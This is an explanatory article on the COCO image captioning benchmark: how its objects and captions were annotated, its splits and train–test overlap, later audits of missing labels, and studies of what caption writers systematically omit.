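# The COCO image captioning benchmark: what its annotators mention, what they leave out, and how that affects evaluation

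## What COCO contains and what image captioning asks

Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a public collection of everyday photographs with human annotations that researchers widely use to train and test computer vision systems. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe its design in *Microsoft COCO*. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, outlined the objects in each picture that were on a fixed list. Workers there also wrote short descriptions, usually five per picture. The outlines made COCO a benchmark for finding objects, and the descriptions made it the usual benchmark for image captioning.

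Image captioning is the task of describing in natural language what an image shows. *From Show to Tell*, a survey by Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues (2021), distinguishes three kinds of caption. Perceptual captions describe low-level visual attributes, non-visual captions give context that the image only implies, and conceptual captions describe the visible entities and how they relate. Researchers mostly aim for conceptual captions, but Stefanini and colleagues point out that these may include or omit attributes, and may cover only the salient parts of the image or finer details too. Two captions of the same image can therefore both be correct even if one mentions many more things than the other.

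COCO uses captions written by people as the standard for what to mention in an image. Evaluators compare a model's caption with these reference captions for the same image, so the model gets little or no credit for a true detail that none of the writers mentioned.

Early captioning systems paired an image-processing network with a language network and only produced captions. Most systems tested today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce or score text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) treats captioning as one of their standard tasks, along with answering questions about an image and finding the image that matches a sentence.

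### The photographs and the list of categories

Lin and colleagues wanted cluttered scenes, to make object recognition harder. A search for "dog" on the photo-sharing site Flickr tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and found that the results usually contained many other things too. The average COCO image has 7.7 labelled objects of 3.5 different types. Only about 10% of the images have a single type of object, against more than 60% in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, two older object datasets. The clutter also affects the captions, because an annotator can't name everything in such a picture in one short sentence.

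A category is one of the object types on COCO's list. Lin and colleagues looked for the nouns people ordinarily use, such as "dog" rather than "German shepherd", and collected 272 candidates, some by asking children aged four to eight to name what they saw. A vote among the co-authors helped cut these to 91. The released data has 80, and its object annotations deliberately omit many things found in an ordinary room. Hat, shoe and eyeglasses were left out because there were too many to outline; mirror, window, door and street sign because they were too ambiguous; plate and desk because they were too easy to confuse with bowl and dining table; and blender and hair brush because they were too rare.

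The list also covers only "things", or countable objects, and leaves out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. A later extension, COCO-Stuff, adds stuff categories. The *COCO* entry in the dataset catalogue FMI Data Index gives 91 of them, which are separate from the 91 proposed object categories.

An instance is one object of a category in one image, and a mask is the outline marking its pixels. Workers first marked which categories an image contained and then located and outlined the instances. Researchers can reduce the masks to presence labels, which record only whether each of the 80 categories occurs in the image. Studies of captions mainly use presence labels.

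### One photograph, three inventories

Take an invented photograph in which a woman cuts a cake while a man watches. The annotators have labelled person, cake, knife, dining table, chair, bottle and clock. A window and some plates are in plain view too, but neither is on the list. Five people have described the picture:

1. "A woman cutting a cake on a wooden table"
2. "A woman is cutting a birthday cake while a man watches"
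3. "Two people standing at a table with a cake"
4. "A lady slices a cake with a large knife"
5. "A man and a woman stand near a decorated cake"

| Visible in the photograph | Presence label | Captions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| person (the woman and the man) | yes | 5 of 5 |
| cake | yes | 5 of 5 |
| dining table | yes | 2 of 5 |
| knife | yes | 1 of 5 |
| chair | yes | 0 of 5 |
| bottle | yes | 0 of 5 |
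| clock | yes | 0 of 5 |
| window | not on the list | 0 of 5 |
| plates | not on the list | 0 of 5 |

So the same photograph has three lists of objects, which are those a viewer can see, those the annotators labelled, and those the caption writers mentioned. In this photograph, every object mentioned was also labelled, and every labelled object is visible. Captions can also mention unlabelled objects, such as a window, because only the annotators are limited to a fixed list of categories. Together, the five caption writers mention four of the seven labelled categories. Each writer mentions at most three, and the average is 2.6.

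These counts depend on treating "woman", "man", "lady" and "people" as names for the category person, and "table" as a name for dining table. None of the captions contains the word "person", so counting only exact category names would give zero mentions of the most prominent thing in the picture.

An omission is something visible in the image that a caption does not mention. All five captions omit the clock. Captions 1 and 4 omit the man, but both still count as mentioning person because a presence label does not distinguish one person from another. A missing label is a visible instance of a listed category that the annotators did not mark. The window and the plates are not missing labels, because nobody asked the annotators to mark them. A cup half hidden behind the bottle would be a missing label if every worker had overlooked it.

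How much people omit depends partly on what they are asked to do. In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014) had nine people look at each of 200 COCO images, draw five boxes each and write a few words about each box. The 9,000 snippets averaged 2.3 words and included "heating vent", "belt buckle" and "chimney", details the researchers thought would rarely appear in a single sentence about the whole image. People could evidently see and name these details, but a request for one sentence gives them little reason to mention them.

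The mention rate puts a number on this tendency. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, write it as

p = P(w = 1 | o = 1),

where o = 1 means that an object is in the image and w = 1 means that a person describing the image uses the associated word. Two of the five writers mentioned the table, but 2/5 is only a scrap of evidence about p for tables, which takes many images with tables in them to estimate. Chen and colleagues define p for single words. Applying it to a category requires the kind of decision about synonyms that the cake captions needed.

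Reporting bias is the systematic difference between what is true and what people say. In COCO, it is the difference between what the images contain and what the captions mention. Because the omissions are systematic, collecting more captions doesn't fill the gaps as it would if annotators left out objects at random. If nearly all annotators leave out clocks on walls, for example, new captions will mostly omit them too.

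Object hallucination is the opposite of omission. It occurs when a model states that an object is in an image when it is not. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) judge hallucination by whether the output is true of the image, not whether it covers everything there, so a caption can omit nearly all of a scene without hallucinating.

The two are easy to mix up because an evaluator usually has only some of the inventories. Suppose a model's caption for the cake photograph mentions a clock, a window and a vase, but there is no vase. None of the three appears in the reference captions. The presence labels confirm the clock and, since vase is on COCO's list, show that the vase is an error. Neither record covers the window, so only a person looking at the photograph can confirm that it is there.

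### Releases and splits

Researchers divide a dataset into training images, validation images for tuning, and test images for the final score. COCO has several such divisions, and results from different divisions are not directly comparable.

| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 release | 82,783 | 40,504 | 40,775 |
| 2017 re-split | 118,287 | 5,000 | 40,670 |
| Karpathy split | 113,287 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

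The 2014 release was meant to be half of COCO. Lin and colleagues announced a second half for 2015, which would have brought the totals to 165,482 training, 81,208 validation and 81,434 test images. Their figures of 328,000 images and 2.5 million instances describe that complete version, but the second half was not released as planned. The only 2015 image files listed by SJTU (2024), a university data repository, are test images, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue puts their number at 81,434. A further 123,000 images came out in 2017 without labels. FMI Data Index gives the size of the released dataset as over 200,000 annotated images and 1.5 million instances. The planned figures are still cited as fact. For example, *HII-DPO* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, credits COCO with over 328,000 images and more than 2.5 million instances in 80 categories, which combines the planned size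 with the released category list.

In 2017 the organisers changed how COCO's images were split between training and validation. The COCO page for that year's detection contest describes the data as the same overall, with the two sets "arranged differently", and both versions have 123,287 training and validation images in total. Voxel51's *coco 2017*, a guide to the dataset, adds that some of those images have no object annotations.

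The rearrangement must have moved at least 35,504 of the 2014 validation images into the 2017 training set, because the 2014 validation set had 40,504 images and the 2017 one has only 5,000. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) also reports the overlap. A model trained on the 2017 training set and tested on 2014 validation images is therefore tested mostly on images it was trained on. The overlap is easy to check because image numbers are consistent across the two versions. The replication study *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) used these numbers to carry annotations from one version to the other.

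Most captioning papers use neither official division. The reference captions for the official test images are private to discourage tuning to the test, so researchers can get scores only by submitting captions to an evaluation server. Karpathy and Fei-Fei instead set aside 5,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing from data with public captions. *KENGIC* (2023), a captioning paper that uses their division, reports that both sets come from the 2014 validation images and that the remaining 30,504 join the original training set to make 113,287 training images.

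That number does not identify the split, however. *RELAY* (2026), a paper on matching images with text, starts from the 2017 training set and holds out its own selection of 5,000 images, which also leaves 113,287 before a handful of further exclusions. The two training sets contain different images, so readers comparing scores need the name of the split and the year of the files.

The captions come in two reference sets, c5 and c40. The c5 set has five reference captions for every training, validation and test image. The c40 set has 40 for each of 5,000 test images that Chen and colleagues picked at random. They collected the extra captions because many automatic scores agree better with human judgement when there are more references. The test references in both sets are private and can be used only through the evaluation server. Scores on the Karpathy test images therefore use about five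 references per image and cannot be compared with c40 scores.

Chen and colleagues report 413,915 training and 202,520 validation captions, exactly five per image, but the files hold slightly more. *RELAY* found 25,014 captions for the 5,000 validation images of 2017, and its training procedure keeps only the first five for each image. Chen and colleagues also collected 379,249 test references, plus one extra caption per test image to measure how well people score. They give the total as 1,026,459, but the parts add up to 1,036,459, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Their forecast of over one and a half million captions, like the figure of 328,000 images, was for a version of COCO that was never finished.

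### COCO in 2026

COCO is still in use after twelve years. Vo describes the COCO captions with the Karpathy split as the typical way to evaluate captioning, and *RELAY*, from November 2026, tests on the 2017 validation images.

COCO is at least as dominant in hallucination testing. Papers in this area often use two tests, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR extracts the objects that a model mentions in its captions and matches them against COCO's annotations, while POPE asks a model yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. *RVSD* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, counts both among the field's standard benchmarks and runs CHAIR on 500 images from the 2014 validation set. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) calls POPE "the standard benchmark" for errors about whether an object exists. New tests also use COCO images. For example, *PVFH-Bench* (October 2026) takes its 258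 images from the 2014 validation set.

Mickus and colleagues built their hallucination dataset from two image collections other than COCO. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) objects that most existing benchmarks draw on Western-centric sources such as COCO and so seldom test a model on culturally specific scenes.

A more immediate problem in interpreting the scores is that models may have trained on the test images. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) describes the 2017 training set as widely used both to pretrain vision-language models and to teach them to follow instructions about images. That set contains most of the 2014 validation images, so a model trained on it has probably seen many of the photographs used to test it with CHAIR.

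## How the objects were labelled and outlined

Workers annotated COCO's objects in stages, and an object could be lost at any of them. Workers in later stages could remove a wrong label, but they had few chances to add an object that everyone before them had missed.

### Choosing the categories and photographs

Lin and colleagues drew 272 candidate categories from PASCAL VOC, from a list of common words for visible objects and from objects named by children. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 based on how often it occurs, how useful it would be in applications and how much it differs from the others. They kept every PASCAL VOC category for compatibility with that older dataset, tried to balance groups such as animals and furniture, and removed categories for which 5,000 instances would be hard to find.

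That process rejected 181 candidates, including tree, pillow, picture frame, table lamp and candle, as well as parts of things, such as face, hand and wheel. Lin and colleagues then left eleven more out of the release, some of them, such as hats and shoes, because they were too common, so an object's absence from the list doesn't mean it is rare or unimportant. Desk was among the eleven, but dropping it did not settle what counts as a dining table, and the problem arises again when evaluators check captions for objects that are not in the image.

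COCO excluded "stuff" because Lin and colleagues wanted to measure how precisely a system can locate individual objects, and sky or grass has no clear boundary to outline. They thought stuff labels would be worth adding later. The exclusion matters more for captions than for detection, because a caption writer can easily mention a beach or a snowy street, and an evaluator can't check either against the 80 categories.

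Besides searching Flickr for pairs of objects, Lin and colleagues searched for objects together with one of 40 scene types, such as kitchen, harbor or playground. They kept at most five photos taken by the same photographer within a short period. Workers then looked through grids of 128 candidates and removed unsuitable pictures, including those with a single object posed in the middle. For categories that rarely appear with others, Lin and colleagues searched for the category alone and filtered the results.

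Searching this way also limits where the photographs come from. DeVries, Misra and colleagues used Flickr's location data to map the images in COCO and two other datasets in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They found that all three severely undersample places with large populations, particularly in Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They attribute this partly to English search words. When they searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

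DeVries and colleagues also tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 54 countries. They were about 15 percentage points more accurate on items photographed in the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Five of the six were commercial services and none is described as a COCO model, so the result is evidence about skewed image collections in general. For COCO, a mention rate estimated from its images applies to objects as they look where the images were taken, and perhaps not elsewhere.

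### Marking which categories are present

Asking a worker 91 yes-or-no questions about every photograph would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues sorted the categories into 11 groups, such as animals, and first asked whether the photograph contained anything from each group. If it did, the worker dragged an icon for each category present onto one example of it. A worker who wrongly skipped a group therefore missed every category from that group in the photograph.

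This stage took about 20,000 worker hours, with eight workers looking at each photograph. If those hours covered all 328,000 planned photographs, each worker averaged about 27 seconds per photograph. That is enough time to find the main objects, but it leaves little time to find small ones, such as a spoon on a crowded kitchen counter.

A category counted as present if any one of the eight workers marked it. This rule lets in false positives, which Lin and colleagues accepted because workers could remove them later. In return it should miss very little. Suppose each worker marks a category with probability p, and the workers decide independently. Then

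P(all eight miss it) = (1 − p)⁸.

If eight workers each independently have at least a 0.5 chance of marking an object, the chance that all of them miss it is at most 0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.004. Lin and colleagues give this bound for unambiguous objects. It does not cover harder objects, and the chance of missing an object rises quickly as each worker becomes less likely to mark it.

| Chance that one worker marks the category | Chance that all eight miss it |
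|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% |

Even if each worker has an average probability of 0.5 of finding an object, eight workers can still miss many objects. If half the objects in a set of photographs are obvious and each worker finds them with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard and each worker finds them with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5. But eight workers will miss about 22% of the objects, nearly all of them hard ones.

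The calculation is also valid only if the workers make their mistakes independently, but they all saw the same photograph in the same interface and worked through the same groups of categories. If 5% of objects are so small or so deeply shadowed that every worker misses them, the miss rate can't fall below 5%, no matter how many workers look.

Lin and colleagues also measured the workers' recall, which is the share of the categories truly present that they find. Seven of the co-authors labelled a set of images themselves, and the combined labels of eight workers had higher recall than any one of these experts. From the way recall rose as they added workers, Lin and colleagues estimated that eight workers find over 99% of the categories that later stages don't reject. But they had defined which categories were truly present by a majority vote of the experts, who often disagreed, so a category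 that most of them overlooked would not count as missed.

The 99% figure also refers to categories in images, not individual objects. In a room with twelve chairs, marking one is enough to label the image "chair", and the other eleven are left for the next stage.

### Locating, outlining and checking the instances

Eight workers per image then placed crosses on the instances of each category that someone had marked, up to 10 per category for each worker. The interface showed them the example from the previous stage and gave them a magnifying glass for finding small objects. This stage took about 10,000 hours. The workers' combined crosses could exceed 10, and some images have as many as 15 outlined instances of one category, though a photograph of a full bookshelf contains far more books than that.

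Outlining was the expensive part. It took 22 worker hours per 1,000 masks, or about 79 seconds per object.

| Stage | Workers | Worker hours |
|---|---|---|
| Category labelling | 8 per image | about 20,000 |
| Instance spotting | 8 per image | about 10,000 |
| Outlining 2.5 million instances | 1 per instance | about 55,000 |

These add up to 85,000 hours, while Lin and colleagues report "over 70,000" for the whole effort. The 2.5 million is the planned total, and the 886,000 masks in the 2014 training and validation sets would have taken about 19,500 hours at the same rate. By either count, outlining took a large share of the hours. A second worker on every mask would have doubled the outlining time, so Lin and colleagues used only one.

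In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation*, Zimmermann, Szeto and Ratle (2023) had several annotators outline the same COCO objects. They found that the reliability of one person's outline depends on whether someone reviews it and on how complex the scene and the shape are.

Lin and colleagues required workers to pass a training task for each category before outlining real objects, and only about one in three passed. Other workers then checked the masks in grids of 64, four of which were known to be bad, and their checks counted only if they caught at least three of those four. Three workers checked each mask at first. If any of them objected, two more looked, and the mask was kept only if at least four of the five approved it. Rejected masks went back to be redone.

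Workers in the verification stage checked existing masks and did not have to say whether the photograph contained an object without one. An object that someone had already found could also be lost. Several workers' crosses often marked the same object, so Lin and colleagues posted the outlining tasks one after another and skipped any cross that an existing mask already covered. If a worker drew one outline around a whole bunch of bananas, the crosses on the individual bananas would have been skipped.

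When a photograph had more than about ten instances of a category, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region. The evaluation software ignores crowd regions, so finding people in the crowd region of a packed stadium doesn't change a detector's score. Crowd regions don't affect labels for whether a category is present, but counting objects from the masks gives too low a number.

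### What later audits found

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of the 2017 masks. They found coarse boundaries, masks that filled in holes, such as the one in a cup's handle, and inconsistent treatment of objects that partly hide each other. Some objects had no mask, and others shared a single mask. The validation set also had 410 pairs of masks that overlapped almost completely, often because one object had been labelled twice, such as an armchair marked as both chair and couch.

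COCO-ReM ("refined masks") is a corrected version of COCO. Its outlines were redrawn with the Segment Anything Model, which produces a mask around whatever a user points to, and missing instances were added from LVIS, a dataset that labels COCO images with 1,203 categories. For the validation set, detectors trained on LVIS were also used to find more candidates, and reviewers accepted 1,056 of the roughly 2,500 they looked at. They also checked every validation mask by eye. The training set went through only the automatic steps.

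Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled the 5,000 validation images from scratch. For each category, three people took turns marking objects, and each could see what the previous ones had found. Other people drew a box around each object, and at least eleven people then voted on what it was.

| Annotations | Images | Original instances | Instances after the audit | Change |
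|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-ReM, validation | 5,000 | 36,781 | 40,689 | +11% |
| COCO-ReM, training | about 118,000 | 860,001 | 1,093,027 | +27% |
| Penquitt and colleagues, validation | 5,000 | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% |

The two validation counts differ by more than 10,000 objects on the same photographs, so the estimate of how many objects COCO missed depends heavily on what the auditors count. Penquitt and colleagues split crowd regions into individual objects, and most of what they added is small. They classed 16,219 objects as missing from COCO, but only 2,685 remain when they require a height of at least 40 pixels and 80% agreement on the category.

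Penquitt and colleagues also had experts search 600 randomly chosen images for unlabelled objects. By that measure, the original annotations miss 13.1% of objects. The new ones miss 6.1%, even though the annotators were told to mark anything they were unsure of and experts gave their work an extra review. The 13.1% does not match the 40% increase, since it would imply only about 42,300 objects in total. The most likely explanation is that the experts treated crowd regions as already labelled, but the figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

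The additions varied widely by category. In the validation set, labelled people rose from 11,004 to 16,667 and birds from 440 to 984, while bears rose only from 71 to 72 and trucks fell from 415 to 330. Many of the 5,663 extra people are probably in photographs that already had at least one person labelled, so adding them doesn't change whether the photograph is labelled as containing a person. The changes in instance counts therefore overstate how often presence labels are wrong. RePOPE, which relabelled the questions in POPE, measured the error rate of presence labels directly.

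These errors affect both the scores and the ranking of detectors. Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP). A predicted outline or box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with an annotated one of the same category, and AP averages the results over ten levels of required overlap and all 80 categories. Singh and colleagues scored fifty detectors, all trained on the original labels. Every one scored higher on COCO-ReM, and some changed rank. Cascade ViTDet-L led Mask2Former Swin-L by 50.0 to 49.7 on the original masks but trailed it by 55.4 to 56.4 on the corrected ones. Mask2Former draws visibly sharper outlines, which had lowered its score against the coarse original masks.

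The rise came mostly from better outlines rather than from adding missing objects. Singh and colleagues scored four strong detectors after each correction step. The detectors' average AP rose from 49.6 to 57.3 when only the outlines improved, then fell to 55.6 after the instances from LVIS were added. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger validation set. But Penquitt and colleagues saw a similar fall on their own boxes, where the AP of Grounding DINO, the best of six detectors, dropped from 56.9 to 52.1, and they attribute it to small, newly labelled objects that detectors fail to find.

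Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings largely stable, which is fair for six detectors of quite different quality, but two neighboring pairs swapped places on COCO. For example, RT-DETR-L led YOLOv8-L by 0.7 points on the original labels and trailed it by 0.6 on the new ones. Both audits suggest that COCO scores can distinguish a good detector from a poor one, but that a gap of a point or less means little.

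*Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) describes a third audit, Sama-COCO, which revised the annotations rather than measuring their errors. The annotation company Sama had up to 500 people at a time rework all 123,287 training and validation images. Starting from the existing annotations, they drew tighter outlines and split up crowd annotations. Sama-COCO has more instances in 47 of the 80 categories but fewer very small ones, because the annotators were told to ignore anything under 10 by 10 pixels.

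The researchers then treated one set of human labels as if it were a model's predictions and scored it against the other, which gave an AP of only 47 to 48 for boxes and 41 to 42 for outlines. These scores slightly understate how well the two sets agree, because AP depends partly on how well predictions are ranked by confidence, and human labels have no ranking. Even so, the best of the fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested got 52.0 for outlines on the original COCO masks, well above the careful human relabelling. A model can evidently learn COCO's annotation habits along with its objects. The Sama researchers say neither dataset is better than the other.

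### Corrected labels in recent work

Some researchers now correct COCO's annotations before testing models on them. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) applied the COCO-ReM procedure to the validation images because of the missing objects and coarse masks. They then removed very small objects, low-resolution images and cases with several possible targets, which left 6,403 annotated objects in 3,560 images. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) took their questions about whether objects exist and how many there are from COCO-ReM for the same reason, and three annotators validated every question. Counting questions need this checking more than existence questions do, since one overlooked object makes a count wrong.

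Some hallucination tests, including the common version of CHAIR, use the 2014 validation images. Most of those images are now in the 2017 training set, where nobody checked the COCO-ReM masks by hand, and Penquitt and colleagues did not relabel them. An evaluator who wants human-checked object labels from either audit has to draw test images from the 5,000 in the 2017 validation set.

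## How the captions were collected and what the instructions change

The caption writers chose what to mention, while the object annotators worked through a fixed list of categories. Chen and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk one photograph at a time, along with the request "Please describe the image", an empty text box and seven short instructions. Nothing on the screen indicated who would read the description or what it was for. The workers wrote independently, and all of COCO's million or so captions came from this form.

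### The seven instructions

The table applies each instruction to the invented photograph of a woman cutting a cake.

| Instruction | Effect on a caption of the cake photograph |
|---|---|
| Describe all the important parts of the scene | The woman and the cake go in, and perhaps the man and the table |
| Do not start with "There is" | Rules out "There is a clock on the wall" |
| Do not describe unimportant details | Discourages any mention of the bottle or the clock |
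| Do not describe possible past or future events | Rules out "They have just finished dinner" |
| Do not describe what a person might say | Rules out "The man asks for a big slice" |
| Do not give people proper names | Rules out "Anna cuts her birthday cake" |
| Write at least eight words | Rules out "A woman cuts a cake" |

Two of the instructions depend on the word "important", which Chen and colleagues left the workers to interpret. One worker may think a man who is watching matters and another may not, and both have followed the instructions. If a caption omits a clock, readers therefore can't tell whether the worker overlooked it or dismissed it as a detail.

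Other caption collections give their writers more guidance. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) reprints the guidelines for Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages. Its writers had to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired friend. They started with the most salient objects and the relation between them, then described the main activity and its attributes, and finished with the background. They still decided what was salient, but they had a reader in mind and a reason to look at the background.

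The eight-word minimum leads COCO's writers to say more. After naming the main subject and what it is doing, a writer usually needs a few more words and can add a place, a second object or an adjective. The minimum doesn't guarantee more objects, though. "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", one of the example captions in Chen and colleagues' paper, has ten words and names two objects.

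Workers seem to have read the rule about past and future events loosely. In another printed example, a baseball batter "readies to swing", which refers to what will happen next. None of the seven instructions calls for the number of objects, their positions, their colours or anything that is absent.

### The earlier collections behind the method

Chen and colleagues modelled their procedure on the work of a group at the University of Illinois. *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Rashtchian, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes the group's first attempt, which used 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC. Workers earned ten cents for describing ten photographs and spent about 24 seconds on each. The group asked them to write simple, concise, complete sentences about the main characters, the setting or the relations between objects, and to use adjectives if possible.

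Many of the results were poor. Some workers missed the main subject, and others guessed at an animal's feelings or made jokes, such as "The goat is ready for hair cut". COCO's rules against imagined speech and events would exclude some of these captions. Rashtchian and colleagues responded by admitting only US residents who had passed a test of English and of recognising good descriptions. The average caption length then rose from 10.0 words to 10.7. COCO's instructions keep the preference for brevity but drop the requests for adjectives and the setting.

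The same group then paid people to caption about 8,000 photographs from Flickr, even though the web is full of captioned photographs. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) explain why in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*. People usually write captions for readers who can see the picture, so they add what it doesn't show. The researchers read 100 captions from a collection of a million that Flickr users had written for their own photographs. Of the 100, 67 gave information that could not be obtained from the image, such as names and places, and another 23 described only a small detail or merely commented on the picture.

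Hodosh and colleagues also rejected very full descriptions, calling those in an older collection, IAPR TC-12, overly detailed. Its descriptions average 23.1 words, and one describes two hostesses beside an airplane who are barely visible in the photograph. The collections that COCO imitated were therefore meant to leave out minor things, so some of what now looks like a defect in the captions was part of the design.

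### Grice's maxims and four kinds of omission

Hodosh and colleagues based their argument on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation cooperate by saying what the purpose of the exchange requires. Elliott (2014), in *Towards Succinct and Relevant Image Descriptions*, sets out Grice's four groups of maxims and applies them to image description:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
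- Quality: do not say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relevance: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Elliott expected that a model that described every object it detected would probably break the maxim of Quantity.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) use the maxims to predict that people leave four kinds of information out of captions, even when they can see or easily infer it.

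The first is position. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Stating the position would give one animal more importance without a reason, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. People do state positions when one object is smaller and easier to move, so they are more likely to write "a poster above a bed" than "a bed under a poster".

Annotators have little reason to give exact numbers, since "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and few readers need the exact figure. They have no reason to mention what is absent, such as parrots in a photo of a cat and a dog. They also have little reason to describe the future. If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will later fall, and a less obvious prediction would lack evidence.

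Kamath and colleagues then searched for these four kinds of statement in COCO and in three collections used to train vision-language models. LAION-2B consists of about two billion images with text from web pages. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes many descriptions that GPT-4 wrote, and Molmo's includes PixMo, a set of long descriptions that people spoke aloud. The researchers used a few keywords for each kind: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. They read 100 matches of each kind in each collection to estimate how many were genuine, since a phrase such as "jeans under $25" contains a keyword but does not describe position.

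| Estimated share of texts with a genuine statement | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

COCO captions mention position and number much more often than web text does, but they almost never mention time or absence. Before the manual check, 12.4% of the LLaVA-1.5 texts seemed to contain a number, but only about half of those were genuine matches. Kamath and colleagues attribute many of the false matches to GPT-4 writing wrong counts and positions.

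These percentages don't measure how often writers leave out something the image shows. A photograph of one dog gives the writer nothing to count, so the 10.4% depends on how many images show several of something as well as on how often people count them. Kamath and colleagues note that few of the COCO images they used in a later experiment had more than two of any object.

The short keyword lists also miss a lot. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched for more words, including "no", "without" and "nobody", and found a negation in 0.54% of COCO captions. That is still rare, but more than twice the 0.2% that Kamath and colleagues found before their manual check. The temporal keywords would similarly miss the batter who "readies to swing".

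### The same photographs under four sets of instructions

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the images, Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 random COCO images under four wordings of the instructions: COCO's, LLaVA-1.5's, PixMo's, and a new one that asked for all four kinds of information. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo wordings ask for the number and positions of objects. The writers, recruited through the website Prolific, had to write at least eight words and could write as many more as they needed.

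| Captions out of 100 with a genuine statement | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 instructions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo instructions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues' instructions | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The changes in negation and time are far too large to be chance. People can describe what is absent and what comes before or after, and about half the captions did so when the instructions asked for it. The result for position is weaker, since the new wording produced 14 statements about position and COCO's produced 8, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 100 captions. The new wording also did worse than the two wordings that asked for fewer things. Asking for four kinds of information at once may have left less room for each.

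Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking annotators for one kind of information doesn't lead them to include the others. This fits the results for time, but it fits those for negation less well. The number of captions containing negation rose from 2 to 12 under the PixMo wording, although nobody had asked for it.

Factors other than wording also matter. In this experiment, COCO's instructions produced about twice the share of positions (8% against 3.7%) and numbers (23% against 10.4%) found in the original COCO captions. The difference may come from permission to write at length or from the pay of $15 an hour. The 100 images may also have contained more groups of things to count than COCO images do on average.

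To test length separately, Kamath and colleagues collected 50 more captions with COCO's instructions but a minimum of 50 words. Ten of these gave a position and 25 gave a number, which is again about double the rate with the eight-word minimum. None contained a negation or a statement about time. Longer captions evidently let people include more of what they already tend to mention.

### Instructions or ordinary communication?

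COCO's instructions forbid remarks about the past and future, so its captions, including the 50-word ones, reveal little about how often people would mention time on their own. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the rule probably lowered the figure for COCO. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo wordings, for which they report no such ban, provide better evidence and produced 0 and 1 temporal statements in 100 captions. LAION's web captions, whose writers had no instructions, rarely mention time either. COCO's rule is enough to explain the gap in COCO, but people would probably have left out most of this information without it.

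Ordinary communication is a stronger explanation for the rarity of negation, since no COCO instruction forbids it. The exceptions also fit Grice's account, in which people mention an absence only when it contradicts what a reader would expect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted the negations in Flickr30K, a similar collection of captioned photographs, and found that more than half (488 of 892 sentences) pointed out a striking absence. Nearly a third of all the negations concerned people without shirts. Annotators rarely agree that an absence is worth mentioning. In 86% of the COCO images with a negation in any caption, only one of the five captions contained one.

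Whether annotators count objects depends on effort as well as relevance. Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, compared COCO captions in English, Chinese and Japanese with the number of labelled objects in each image. In all three languages, captions use numbers more often as the object count rises to four and less often beyond that, while words such as "some" and "a few" keep becoming more common. Four is also about the most objects people can take in at a glance without counting.

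This pattern fits the maxims, which allow for the speaker's effort, but it would also appear if workers wanted to finish quickly. Rashtchian and colleagues' first workers earned an average of $1.30 an hour, so they had a good reason to skip slow work such as counting the sheep in an image. Kamath and colleagues paid much better, but they promised a bonus for extra time only after the task, so that writers would still keep their captions short. Their experiment shows that the omitted information isn't too difficult to put into words, but not whether people left it out because a reader wouldn't need it or because it was extra work.

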